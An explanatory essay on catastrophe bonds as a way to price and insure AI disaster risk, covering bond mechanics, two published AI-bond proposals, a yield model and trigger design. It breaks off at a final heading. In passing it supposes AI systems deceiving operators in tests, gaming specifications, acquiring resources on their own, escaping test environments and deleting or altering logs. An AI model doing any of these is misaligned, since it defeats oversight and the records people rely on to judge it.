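# Catastrophe bonds as a market price for the risk of AI disasters

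## How a catastrophe bond works and why its price might reveal AI risk

A catastrophe bond is a bond whose investors lose some or all of their principal if a defined disaster occurs. Insurers have used them since the 1990s, mostly to pass the cost of hurricanes and earthquakes on to investors, who earn a high yield in years without such a disaster. The yield has to compensate investors for the chance of losing their principal, so it partly reflects how likely they think the disaster is.

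Several writers on AI policy have suggested AI bonds, catastrophe bonds whose trigger would be a disaster caused by an AI system. So far these exist only as a proposal. The obvious candidates to pay for them are the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The bonds could compensate victims, and their price could help governments and insurers estimate the yearly chance of an AI disaster, for which they want an agreed figure but have none.

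### The money in one bond

Suppose a Florida insurer can survive a hurricane that costs it $1 billion but would struggle with a larger loss. It wants $100 million of protection for three years. It could buy reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy from other insurers, or it could sponsor a catastrophe bond, which means buying the protection through the bond.

The insurer sets up a special purpose vehicle, a company whose only business is this bond. Investors pay $100 million into the vehicle, which invests the money in safe assets, such as short-term US government debt, and holds them as the bond's collateral. Because the money is already set aside, the insurer doesn't have to worry that whoever sold it protection will go bust after a severe storm.

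Each year investors receive the interest on the government debt held as safe collateral, plus a payment from the insurer called the spread. If the spread is 6%, the insurer pays $6 million a year, and if government debt yields 4%, investors earn 10% in total. If no disaster triggers the bond within three years, the vehicle returns the $100 million to investors and closes.

The trigger is the contractual condition that makes investors lose principal. For this bond, it is a single hurricane that costs the insurer more than $1 billion. That amount is the attachment point, the size of loss at which the bond starts to pay the sponsor. Once the loss reaches $1.1 billion, the bond has paid out everything it holds. The losses between these two amounts are the layer the contract covers, and the insurer can protect other layers with other contracts or bear them itself. Investors lose nothing if a storm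 costs the insurer $950 million, $30 million if it costs $1.03 billion, and all their principal if it costs $1.5 billion.

Most real bonds also pay according to the sponsor's own losses. Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) puts these at 81% of the money raised that quarter, with another 15% tied to the losses of the whole insurance industry. Just over 3% went into bonds with a parametric trigger, which depends on a measurement of the event, such as wind speed at named weather stations or hours of outage. *Parametrix places $35m cloud outage cat bond for Hannover Re* (Wells, 2026) describes a small bond that pays after sustained downtime at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. A measurement is quick to check and hard to dispute. The drawback is basis risk, the risk that the payout does not match the sponsor's loss. For example, a hurricane can destroy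 property the insurer covers but miss the weather stations, so the bond does not pay.

To judge whether 6% is enough, investors start with a model. If a modelling firm simulates 10,000 hurricane seasons and finds that the bond loses all its principal in 100 of them and half in another 200, losses total $20 billion over 10,000 years. That is $2 million a year, or 2% of the principal. This 2% is the expected loss, the model's estimate of the average share of principal that investors lose per year. It differs from the chance of a payout, which here is 3% a year. An expected loss of 2% is ordinary. *Cat bond market breadth expands* (Evans, 2026) reports that new bonds cluster between 1% and 3%.

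The multiple is the ratio of the spread to the expected loss, which is three in the example. The load is the part of the spread above the expected loss, here four percentage points. These proportions are realistic too. Insurance Insider's *ILS market scopes potential for data centre risk transfer* gives average multiples of 2.4 for parametric bonds and 3.2 for bonds that follow the sponsor's losses.

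The load makes a bond's price hard to interpret. If investors wanted no reward for bearing risk, a 6% spread would mean that they expected to lose 6% a year, or, on a bond that pays all or nothing, that they saw roughly a 6% yearly chance of disaster. Economists call a probability calculated from a price in this way the risk-neutral probability. It differs from the real probability, and in the example it would be three times the model's estimate. Even for hurricanes, it is hard to know how much of the spread to subtract as load.

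### The market that exists

Hurricane Andrew struck Florida and the Gulf coast in 1992 and drove some insurers out of business. Henry and North's *How catastrophe bonds help manage climate risks* traces the bonds to the search for new capital after a series of such losses. *How important is liquidity to accessing ILS capital* dates the first one to 1996. Insurers liked that a bond lasts three to five years, while reinsurance usually has to be renegotiated every year, and that a clear trigger leaves less room for disputes over claims.

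The market is large and growing quickly. In late November 2026, *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*, the home page of the trade publication Artemis, listed $67.6 billion in outstanding bonds. Artemis tracks every deal it can find. Sponsors had issued $22 billion of that total during 2026, compared with a record $25.6 billion in all of 2025.

Some sponsors of catastrophe bonds are not insurers, so a software company that sponsored one for AI risk would be unusual but not the first from outside the insurance industry. Jamaica received the full $150 million from a World Bank bond after Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, as Henry and North recount, and sponsored another for $200 million the following May. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power uses a bond to cover wildfire losses.

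The buyers are mostly professionals. Some specialise in these bonds, such as Fermat Capital Management, a Connecticut hedge fund manager profiled in Bloomberg Law's *Hedge Fund Fermat Calls Surge in Cat-Bond Sales Breathtaking* (2026). Pension funds and other large institutions buy too, often through specialist funds. Sponsors sell most catastrophe bonds under Rule 144A, a US rule that lets big institutions trade securities among themselves without a public offering, so members of the public can generally invest only through a fund. Buyers like the yield, and they also like that hurricanes are unrelated to recessions, which makes the bonds useful to own when shares are falling for other reasons.

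Catastrophe bonds are a type of insurance-linked security (ILS), an investment whose return depends on insured events. AM Best's *Catastrophe Bond Market Growth Accelerates as Loss Multipliers Compress* (2026) estimates the ILS market at $120 billion at the end of 2025, with bonds on property disasters making up about half. The rest includes sidecars, through which investors take a share of an insurer's premiums and losses; industry loss warranties, which pay when the whole industry's losses from an event pass a set figure; and longevity swaps, which pay if pensioners live longer than expected. Many of these are private contracts that the investor holds to the end. The main reason to prefer catastrophe bonds for a running estimate of a risk is that they trade after issue, so their prices can move with the news.

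### Why governments and insurers want a price for AI risk

Insurers normally calculate premiums from past claims, but there are none for the AI disasters that worry people most, such as an AI-run attack that wrecks a power grid. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) adds that one such event could cost more than any single insurer's capital and could strain reinsurers as well.

Waiting for more loss data may not help much. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, note that the length of task an AI agent can finish on its own has been doubling about every four months, so a risk model fitted to last year's losses describes systems that few people still use. Many losses would also occur at once, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, and a fault in one model could hit thousands of policyholders on the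 same day. Trout and colleagues call the risk from frontier AI agents "largely unpriced and invisible", because most of it falls under older cyber and liability policies that never mention AI. The lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance and so has an interest in describing the risk this way, but insurers' own behaviour supports the description.

Insurers are withdrawing from AI risk. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), more than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from coming policies, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions and found a more mixed picture. Some insurers openly cover narrow problems, such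 as a model whose accuracy decays or a chatbot that invents facts. The paper judged only the failure of a widely used model, which would bring claims from many sides at once, to be a truly new problem for insurance. CSIS puts the top limits for specialist cover at $25 million to $50 million per customer and reports that OpenAI's total cover stops at about $300 million, while Anthropic has agreed to a single settlement of $1.5 billion. These sums are for ordinary lawsuits, and a disaster would cost far more.

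When losses are large enough, the government ends up paying, whether or not anyone has planned for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion as a sum that insurers could feasibly cover in full or in large part. For disasters that commercial insurers will not cover, its author has argued that the government could openly act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a risk-based premium. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 US law on compensation for nuclear accidents.

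A government that indemnified developers would need some basis for its fee. If it guaranteed $50 billion and the chance of a disaster using up the guarantee were one in a thousand per year, the break-even fee would be $50 million a year. If the chance were one in a hundred, the fee would be $500 million. A developer could easily absorb the first fee, but the second would be a significant expense, and nothing in the claims record would help an official choose between them. If the fee were too low, taxpayers would subsidise the riskiest work, and if it were too high, it would tax work that may be fairly safe.

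Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, observes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. This would cost little and could start soon, but an insurer that prices a hypothetical disaster loses nothing if its estimate is poor.

The case for a catastrophe bond rests on investors having money at stake. Knowledge about AI disasters is scattered. Engineers at the developers know how their models misbehave in testing, security researchers know how fragile a payment network is, and lawyers have a sense of what a court would make a company pay. Nobody has all of it, and some of the people who know most have reasons to keep quiet. A traded bond would give them, or at least the funds that hire them, a reason to act on what they know. A fund that thought a 6% spread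 more than made up for the risk would buy, pushing the spread down. A fund that thought the risk was worse would sell or stay away, and the next sponsor would have to offer more. Investors who judged badly would lose money and, in time, have less to bet with. The result would be a single number, in per cent per year, that a finance ministry could look up on any trading day and that would move when a company released a new model or an AI agent broke out of a test. Expert surveys and developers' reports on their own safety don't provide that.

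Reti and Weil make a version of this argument. They expect AI bonds to help reinsurers discover prices and to give investors a direct way to express a view on AI risk. They also count a failed sale as information, because if nobody will buy the bonds at a plausible price, that suggests the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. This inference seems too quick, since investors also turn down contracts because they cannot understand them or because the deal is too small to be worth the work.

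A more basic reason for caution is that the hurricane market does not show that investors can estimate a probability from scratch. A modelling firm with more than a century of storm records gives them the expected loss, and they negotiate what multiple of it the bond should pay. For an AI bond, the expected loss would be missing or little better than a guess, so investors would have to work out both it and the multiple when they set the price.

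### Bonds on data centres are something else

An "AI catastrophe bond" could be confused with another product that the same market is trying to build, which would cover the data centres that AI needs. Each of these sites can now concentrate billions of dollars of value in one place. Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026) puts construction costs at up to $20 billion for one location, before the owner installs the technology. Insurance Journal's *Ex-Credit Suisse Team Plans $1 Billion Fund for Data Center Insurance Risk* (2026) cites an S&P Global estimate that the insurable value of a single site will reach as much as $30 billion, about three times that of some of the world's biggest bridges.

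The dangers are physical. Swiss Re's modelling suggests that over 40% of US data centre capacity may sit in zones with significant to very high tornado activity, and that more than a quarter may face at least three days of large hail a year. Fire and water leaks from cooling systems are also concerns. Artemis, in *Data centre risk transfer news*, expects catastrophe bonds for data centres to cover mainly earthquakes and hurricanes. In late November 2026 it still described these bonds as "being discussed and designed", though owners and insurers were already using some other ILS arrangements. Willard (2026), in *ILS capital can absorb data centre exposures*, reported on 1 December that people in the ILS business at a webinar thought their investors could absorb the risk but saw problems with pricing and the concentration of value in one place.

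The spread on such a bond would rise with the number of tornadoes in Texas, but it would not change if a model in the building learned to deceive its operators. It should also hardly change if the building instead held a bank's payroll servers of equal value. The price therefore would not measure how AI systems behave. Readers who see a headline about the first AI catastrophe bond would need to know what triggers a payout to judge whether its price reflects AI risk.

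As of early December 2026, nobody had issued a bond that pays when an AI system causes a disaster. The record 48 deals that Artemis lists for the second quarter of the year cover storms, earthquakes, floods, wildfires and similar hazards. In September, *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) reported that Brittany Baker of CyberCube, a cyber risk modelling firm, saw AI as a future factor for catastrophe bond investors. At that point, nobody had issued a new cyber bond under Rule 144A in 2026 either. Trout and colleagues mention catastrophe bonds only as one possible tool for the most extreme AI losses, alongside government backstops and a mutual insurer owned by AI developers. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) suggested that "societal-scale AI incidents" might bring a market into being, but its prices would then come too late to warn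 of those incidents.

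## Two published designs for AI bonds

Two published proposals describe who would sponsor an AI bond, what would determine its coupon and who would check on the developer. Both rely on outside auditors, and neither has a method for estimating the yearly chance of an AI disaster.

### A coupon tied to a safety index

The first proposal, from January 2026, is by Reti, who heads a startup that measures AI risk, and Weil, a law professor who studies liability for AI harm. They want frontier developers to sponsor the bonds themselves, each through a special purpose vehicle like the ones insurers use for hurricanes.

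They think developers may want this protection because courts have barely begun to settle what AI companies owe. Seven families sued developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide, and much larger claims could follow. If developers still chose not to use the bonds, regulators could require a minimum amount of bond cover for a licence, much as they require liability cover for nuclear plants and offshore drilling.

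The most unusual part of the design is the coupon, the developer's yearly payment to investors. It would combine a base rate with a surcharge that varies with the developer's score on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent grade of its safety practices and operational controls. Nobody has built this index yet. Reti and Weil suggest that an industry consortium or a standards body could assemble it from the work of groups that already test frontier models, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Developers would have to publish risk measurements and give auditors access, which Reti and Weil consider a benefit in itself.

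Some existing catastrophe bonds have a similar feature, called a variable reset. Artemis explains that an insurer whose business has grown can keep the same layer of protection even though the bond is now more likely to pay. A formula in the contract then raises the spread to match the new expected loss, and the contract limits how far the expected loss can move. For a hurricane bond, a model estimates the new expected loss. An audit would produce a grade instead, and somebody would have to decide how much a bad grade should add to the coupon. To decide that properly, they would need to know how much the bad practice raises the chance of a disaster.

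The surcharge also makes the bond's price harder to interpret. Suppose a bond pays a 10% spread and a poor audit raises it to 12%. If investors agree that 12% is right for the new risk, the bond keeps trading at face value, and someone watching only the price would see no change. If they think the developer should be paying 15%, the price falls by up to three cents on the dollar for each year the bond has left. An observer could work out what spread investors want from the price and the coupon, but only if people are trading the bond.

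### What $50 million a year would buy

To illustrate the cost, Reti and Weil take an expected loss of 2% a year. They say the true probability is highly uncertain, and they don't derive the 2% from anything. To this they add a "risk multiple" of four to six times the expected loss, as a reward for taking on a risk that nobody understands well:

2% + (4 × 2%) = 10%

2% + (6 × 2%) = 14%

They then suppose that five developers (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) each pay $10 million a year. Dividing the $50 million total by 14% gives $357 million of cover, and dividing it by 10% gives $500 million.

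Reti and Weil calculate the coupon by multiplying the expected loss by a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6, then adding the expected loss. The market's multiple is the whole coupon divided by the expected loss, so their coupon of 10% to 14% is a market multiple of 5 to 7. The difference matters because they compare their 4 to 6 with a historical range of 2 to 5 from Artemis's data. If they had meant 4 to 6 in the market's sense, the coupon would be 8% to 12%, and $50 million would buy $417 million to $625 million of cover.

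Either way, this protection is expensive. On Reti and Weil's own assumptions, the developers would pay $50 million a year for cover that pays out $7 million to $10 million in an average year, which is five to seven times the expected loss. Artemis puts the average multiple on new bonds at 2.29 in the second quarter of 2026, down from a second-quarter record of 4.82 in 2023. At a multiple of 2.29, the developers' $50 million would buy nearly $1.1 billion of cover. Some bonds pay more than ten times their expected loss, but mostly when that loss is below 1%. Cover for a new and poorly understood risk should cost more than cover for a Florida hurricane, though nobody knows how much more.

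If each developer sponsored its own bond, it would have $71 million to $100 million of cover. That would be a modest addition to the roughly $300 million of insurance OpenAI already has, and is much less than Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Reti and Weil call their total a minimum and think mandates, wider participation and growing confidence could expand the market to $3–5 billion within years.

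The small size also weakens the incentive to be careful, which they consider at least as important as the compensation. If the surcharge could raise a developer's coupon from 10% to 14%, the difference between the best and worst grades on a $100 million bond would be $4 million a year. They say frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, so it is hard to imagine one delaying a model to save $4 million. If each developer had $1 billion of cover, the difference would be $40 million, which a finance department might at least notice.

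### Developers choose the trigger

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes covering a different kind of event. It sets aside extinction and other extreme scenarios and focuses on "rogue behaviour" by present-day systems, meaning a documented departure from a system's stated objectives or safety policies that does harm or seriously misleads people. Examples include specification gaming, where a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose, and a chatbot that keeps making confident errors where accuracy matters. Unless the developer set the threshold very high, the price of a bond on such events would reflect the reliability of the developer's products more than the risk of a catastrophe.

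They deliberately do not specify what should trigger a payout, because they think outsiders cannot foresee how these systems will fail and any fixed list would soon be out of date. Instead, the developer defines the event and the threshold before the sale, auditors grade both the definition and the developer's risk management, and investors decide what yield they want. After a payout event, the money goes straight from escrow to the victims, without years of litigation.

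Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to demand a higher yield if the trigger is too vague or too narrow. This is plausible for a vague trigger, because investors can't tell when they will lose their money. But investors should accept a lower yield for a narrow trigger, because they lose money only when the bond pays out, which it will almost never do. A narrow trigger would hurt the victims, who have no say in the price. Papyshev and colleagues' own model leads to the same conclusion.

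### How the model sets a yield

In the model, a single representative investor has one unit of money and puts all of it into either a safe asset or the bond. The safe asset returns r, so r = 1.04 means 4% interest. The bond returns R if no disaster triggers a payout and zero if one does.

Let Z be the impact of the AI system, with harms counted as negative numbers. The bond pays out if Z is at or below a threshold τ. The investor believes that Z follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with mean μ and a width set by s. The chance of a payout, as the investor sees it, is then

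p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

The investor values an amount of money w at 1 − e^(−aw), where a is the degree of risk aversion. Under this formula each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, and having nothing is worth zero. The safe asset is therefore worth 1 − e^(−ar), and the bond is worth (1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) on average. If the bond were the better deal, money would pour into it and push its return down, so in equilibrium the two are equal:

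(1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

Solving for R gives the extra return that the bond must offer, which is its spread:

R − r = (1/a) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − p × e^(ar)))

With a safe return of 1.04 and a 2% chance of losing everything, the formula gives these results:

| Risk aversion (a) | Spread | Multiple | Chance of loss at which nobody buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 points | 1.1 | 100% |
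| 1 | 3.8 points | 1.9 | 35% |
| 3 | 19.4 points | 9.7 | 4.4% |

Even an investor who doesn't mind risk wants slightly more than two points, because a payout also wipes out the interest. How much more an investor wants depends heavily on their risk aversion, a. Values of a between about 2.3 and 2.7 give the 10% to 14% that Reti and Weil arrive at. The same spread can also come from quite different beliefs about the chance of a payout. An investor with a risk aversion of 1 would ask for 19.4 points if they believed that chance was 8.8%, more than four times the chance in the table.

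The last column follows from how the investor values money. No amount is worth more than 1 to the investor, so some risks are too high for any return to offset. Reti and Weil treat an unsold bond as a signal of high risk, but in this model a bond could go unsold because bold investors saw a 40% chance of a payout or because cautious ones saw a 5% chance.

The figure of 19 points also assumes that the investor puts all their money into one bond. An equally risk-averse fund that put 5% of its money into the bond and the rest into the safe asset would want only about 2.3 points. Real funds spread their money, so the model probably exaggerates the reward they would demand because of risk aversion alone.

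Papyshev and colleagues prove two propositions. The first is that the yield falls as μ rises, so a developer whose system does more good and less harm pays less. When the chance of a payout is 2%, the threshold lies about 3.9 widths (3.9 times s) below the mean. Safety work that raised the mean by one width would cut that chance to about 0.75% and, at a risk aversion of 1, reduce the spread from 3.8 points to 1.4. But p depends on the distance between the mean and the threshold, so a developer that lowered the threshold by one width would save the same amount without making its system any safer. A low yield might therefore reflect either a careful developer or a threshold set so low that the bond hardly ever pays out.

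The second proposition is that the yield rises with s whenever the threshold lies below the mean. In the same example, halving the width would reduce the chance of a payout to 0.04% and the spread to almost nothing, while making the width half as large again would raise the chance to 7% and the spread to 14.7 points. The authors conclude that a developer can lower its costs just by explaining its system better, even if the system itself stays the same. (If investors expected an average outcome worse than the threshold, more certainty would raise the yield, but the authors assume that nobody would tolerate such a system on the market.)

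This conclusion assumes that μ stays the same as investors learn more, but some disclosures would change μ. If a developer published tests in which its model deceived its operators, investors would be less uncertain about the model but would also consider it riskier, and the yield could easily rise. A developer that expected this would prefer not to publish the tests, so the second proposition is a better argument for compulsory audits than for relying on the market to encourage disclosure.

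### Where the probability comes from

Trading in AI bonds was supposed to combine what engineers, security researchers and lawyers separately know. Reti and Weil's arithmetic can't show this happening, because it assumes the 2% from the start. A real sale would be more informative, since investors could reject the 2% and bargain for a higher coupon. After the sale, though, the surcharge would change with the index, and trading would add information only where investors disagreed with the index.

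The model in *AI Risk Bonds* can't show it either. It has one investor with one set of beliefs, so there is no scattered knowledge to combine, and the yield reflects those beliefs whether or not they are right. In the accompanying proposal, the beliefs come from auditors, who would evaluate a system's μ and s. But Papyshev and colleagues also write that auditors cannot predict the unpredictable and can only certify that a developer manages its risks according to the state of the art. It's not clear how anyone would derive a mean and a width from such a certificate.

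They don't expect investors to know much about AI safety, and say that investors "need only compare yields across bonds with different auditor ratings". If everyone did that, no one would add any knowledge, and the yield would reflect only the auditor's rating and a reward for taking on risk.

Papyshev and colleagues reply that ordinary bond investors rely on credit ratings too, and that once investments depend on the ratings, people will pay to make them more accurate. But before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies paid by issuers gave top grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed. Papyshev and colleagues acknowledge this conflict of interest and suggest that a neutral body could assign auditors in rotation, auditors could be barred from consulting for the companies they grade, and an oversight board could re-examine some reports at random. These rules would help stop auditors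 from grading their clients too generously, but even an honest auditor would have no good way to turn test results into a yearly probability of disaster.

They also ask why a developer shouldn't set aside its own money, since the bond doesn't pool many independent risks as an insurer does. They answer that the bond's collateral is sure to be available after a disaster that might bankrupt an insurer. That is a fair point against insurance, but a developer could get the same certainty by putting $100 million of its own into escrow, and it would pay no spread. The developer would then bear the loss itself, however, and the public would get no outside opinion of the risk.

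In July 2026, Trout and colleagues questioned how much that opinion would be worth. They cite Reti and Weil for the idea that bonds could bring private information together, but think the product's complexity and the developers' superior knowledge would limit this in practice. Someone would still have to assess and quantify the risk before the bond could be sold, which would be expensive. They conclude that bonds "cannot substitute for the machinery of standard setting, underwriting, and auditing". They also consider bonds a costly form of cover, because investors have to put up the whole sum in advance. Weil is a listed co-author of their report, but they note that listed co-authors don't necessarily agree with all of it.

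The objection is right about the order of the work, but both designs include auditing. Reti and Weil's index would consist of audits, and they expect the first bonds to be small and bespoke while the methods mature. A bond could add a check on the auditors. If a developer had an excellent grade and investors still wanted 15%, a regulator would have good reason to ask why. For this check to work, at least some investors would have to know things about the developer that the auditors had missed or played down.

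Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) doubt that bond markets can do much without data on past losses, and there is none for AI. They propose making insurers price hypothetical AI disasters instead, which would improve estimates of how much a disaster would cost. But the terrorism exercise they want to copy doesn't require insurers to estimate how likely the attack is, so an official who ran one for AI would still not know whether to use a probability of 2% or 0.2% in Reti and Weil's formula. At 0.2%, the same $50 million a year would buy ten times as much cover as at 2%.

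## What event would make an AI bond pay

The right figure for Reti and Weil's formula, 2% or 0.2%, depends partly on what the contract counts as a disaster. A bond's price reflects the chance of its trigger, which can differ a lot from the chance of the disaster people have in mind. Hurricane Odile hit Mexico's Baja California in September 2014 and caused more than $1 billion in losses. Mexico's disaster fund had sponsored a hurricane bond that would pay only if the storm's central pressure fell below 932 millibars. The pressure stayed above that level and the bond paid nothing, according to the OECD's *Benefits and challenges of developing catastrophe bond markets*.

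That bond's spread would have been a misleading guide to the chance of a billion-dollar hurricane. Mexico and its investors could agree to base payment on air pressure, but nobody has agreed on a comparable measurement for AI disasters, so a sponsor would have to choose among several imperfect triggers.

### Triggers that depend on losses

The most common type of trigger, an indemnity trigger, is based on the sponsor's own losses. The sponsor reports its claims, and an outside reviewer checks them. The sponsor has almost no basis risk, but the checking is slow. The OECD's *Catastrophe bonds in Asia and the Pacific* cites an estimate of two to three years for a payout, compared with about three months for other triggers.

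The sponsor can also influence its own losses. Wharton's *Cat Bond Primer* (2021) warns that an insurer might relax its underwriting or claims handling once investors share the cost. A study described by the OECD found that sponsors of these bonds were less careful before a disaster, but found no sign that they handled claims more loosely afterward.

A frontier developer would have much more influence over its losses than a hurricane insurer has, because it decides which models to release and how well to guard them. Those losses would mostly be legal bills, settlements and damages, and the developer would decide when to settle and for how much. If investors were covering the last $100 million of a $400 million claim, the developer would have less reason to fight it. Making the developer bear a large first loss, and a share of everything above it, would reduce this problem. Another drawback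 is that an indemnity bond covers only the developer's losses. If nobody managed to sue the developer, it would lose nothing, and the bond would pay nothing towards the public's losses.

A bond with an industry-loss trigger pays if the total losses of all insurers pass a threshold. A specialist firm, such as Property Claim Services in the US or PERILS in Europe, estimates the total, and a single sponsor can do little to change that estimate. Walkers' *Constructs in industry loss cat bonds* (2024) says this neutrality can also make payouts quicker, though the sponsor takes on basis risk because its share of the losses may be larger than expected. Insurers already use this trigger for deliberate human acts. AXA XL sponsored a US terrorism bond with one in 2026, as reported in Artemis' *AXA XL’s new catastrophe bond* (2026).

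Reti and Weil suggest a version based on total AI-attributed losses across the industry. This would avoid arguments over which developer was at fault, but they acknowledge that it could weaken the incentive to be careful, since careful developers would share the cost of other companies' failures. Somebody would still have to decide which losses to attribute to AI.

If the total includes only insured losses, the bond's spread could fall without AI becoming any safer. As insurers exclude AI from more of their policies, the same disaster will produce a smaller insured loss and be less likely to reach the threshold.

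A modelled-loss trigger uses a calculated loss instead of counting claims. After a hurricane, a modelling firm enters the storm's path and wind speeds into a computer model that the parties agreed on before the sale, along with a database of insured buildings. The bond pays if the calculated loss reaches a threshold. This is faster than waiting for claims, and the sponsor can't inflate the result by handling claims carelessly. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026) puts the basis risk below that of a parametric trigger, but the model can still be wrong. When Hurricane Sandy struck the Caribbean in 2012, a regional insurance pool paid nothing to three badly hit countries. For two of them, the modelled losses were below the threshold.

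To do the same for a faulty AI model, the modelling firm would need to know how many companies use it, what they use it for and what an hour of wrong answers costs each of them. Developers have some of this information, but it changes whenever customers switch models. The firm would have even less information for modelling a cyberattack run by AI.

### Measurements, courts and escrow

Bonds with parametric triggers pay out fastest. A Mexican government bond paid $150 million five weeks after the September 2017 Chiapas earthquake. Usually an official body takes the measurement, and a calculation agent, a company named in the contract, works out the payment. This leaves the sponsor little room to interfere, though the OECD warns that a government could put pressure on its own weather service. Measurements can also be disputed. After Hurricanes Odile and Patricia, storm chasers reported pressures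 that differed from the official figures, which delayed payouts on Mexican bonds by three months.

Reti and Weil mention, as a possible parametric trigger, an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own. The evidence would probably be in the developer's own logs, so the sponsor would control the data that determine whether the bond pays. The logs could also be unreliable when they were most needed. In the early years of catastrophe bonds, hurricanes knocked out many US wind gauges, and only stations that had escaped the worst winds sent readings. Similarly, a model that broke out of its test environment might delete or alter the logs. An auditor with its own copy of the logs would make this trigger more credible.

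A bond could instead pay when a court orders the developer to pay damages above a set amount. Reti and Weil consider this trigger accurate but slow. If only a judgment counted, the developer would also have a reason to refuse to settle with victims, because it would receive money from the bond only if it went to court and lost.

Large lawsuits can outlast a catastrophe bond. The US Supreme Court did not rule on punitive damages for the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill until 2008. Contracts often let the sponsor keep investors' money past maturity while it works out the losses from a known event, but only for a limited time. If a disaster struck six months before an AI bond matured and the contract allowed a two-year extension, victims would have two and a half years to win a final judgment before the extension ended.

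The price of such a bond would therefore include a forecast about the courts. If investors saw a 1% yearly chance of a disaster and a 25% chance that victims would then win in time, they would put the yearly chance of a payout at 0.25%. A ruling that made developers harder to sue would lower that chance further. Trout and colleagues favour strict liability for certain catastrophic harms, which would make a developer pay even if it had not been careless, as with nuclear accidents. They expect insurers to concentrate on the technology if they can worry less about legal manoeuvres. Strict liability would also make the price of a court-based bond easier to interpret, but victims would still have to prove that the developer's model caused the harm.

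Reti and Weil think the most practical early design may be a hybrid, in which a specified technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court releases it after confirming liability. The bond's collateral already sits in a separate company, so escrow would mainly stop the money from returning to investors when the bond matures. Victims could be sure that the money existed, but they would still have to wait for the court to release it. Investors might have their money locked up for years and would want a higher spread. The bond would also pay less often than one with either condition alone, because an attack that caused no detected technical failure would never move the money into escrow, even if the victims had a strong case in court.

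### What counts as an AI disaster

Any trigger that mentions AI needs a rule for deciding when AI caused a loss. Leung and colleagues point out that AI might be the cause, the tool somebody used, the product that failed or part of the background. Suppose criminals use a faked video of a chief executive to trick an employee into sending them money. The AI system worked as intended, and an insurer could treat the loss as ordinary fraud.

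Misuse is a particularly difficult case. The bond that Papyshev and colleagues propose covers systems that depart from their stated objectives or safety policies, so it might not pay when a model does what a criminal asks. A developer could argue that its policy required the model to refuse such requests, so the system fails whenever a criminal tricks it into complying. Either rule could work if the contract stated it clearly. But if the bond covers misuse, its price also reflects how many people want to cause a disaster and how good the police are at stopping them.

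Attacks by states are another gap in coverage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists war-like acts among the usual exclusions in insurance policies. In ITPro's *UK insurer announces ‘world-first’ cyber catastrophe bond*, the head of Beazley says cyber policies do not cover attacks that arise from conflict or are sponsored by states. An AI bond could omit this exclusion, but then investors would also have to estimate the chance of war. If the bond kept the exclusion, a payout could depend on whether a government blamed another country, perhaps using secret evidence.

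The contract must also define what counts as a single event. Gen Re notes that the parties to an indemnity bond have to agree on this and on how long losses can accumulate. A hurricane has a name and lasts for days, but a flawed model might give slightly wrong advice to thousands of companies for six months. Many separate AI-assisted attacks could also do great damage even if none was large enough to trigger a bond. Artemis reported in July 2026 that the investment manager Man Group sees this as good for investors. Man Group thinks existing cyber bonds should be fairly well protected from advanced AI models because they cover single events and have high attachment points.

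Leung and colleagues see a deeper difference between a hurricane and the failure of a widely used model. A hurricane comes from outside the insurance system, and its losses rise with something that people can measure. A model failure has no obvious severity scale. Their paper compares six ways to cover the losses when such a failure hits many companies at once and ranks them by how soon each might appear:

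| Order | Arrangement | What would lead to a payment | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Promise by the model's provider to cover some claims | A claim under the customer's contract | Uncertain legal costs |
| 2 | Customers use several providers and demand guarantees | A breach of service terms, an outage report or a failed backup test | Dependence on one provider |
| 3 | Insurer owned by its policyholders | Members' claims from an agreed list of AI incidents | The cost of cover |
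| 4 | Reinsurance pool | Total claims from a named provider's failure | Many claims at once |
| 5 | Catastrophe bond | An outage, a withdrawn model or total claims above a threshold | Extreme losses |
| 6 | Government backstop | An official declaration and losses above a threshold | Losses too large for private capital |

They say AI catastrophe bonds have not appeared because there is no accepted parametric trigger. A provider might have an outage, withdraw a model or publish a report on a failure, but none of these would necessarily match insurers' losses. They expect bonds to become plausible only after the market has collected enough data on incidents to define a trigger.

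This can't be the whole explanation, since most catastrophe bonds pay out based on the sponsor's own losses. An insurer with a large portfolio of AI policies could in principle sponsor one without a parametric trigger. The bond would still need a credible estimate of expected loss, which is probably harder to supply than a trigger. Leung and colleagues also rate the sponsor's ability to influence the outcome as low, but they are considering insurers, who don't control the models. That rating would not apply to a bond sponsored by an AI developer.

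### A trigger that works for cloud outages

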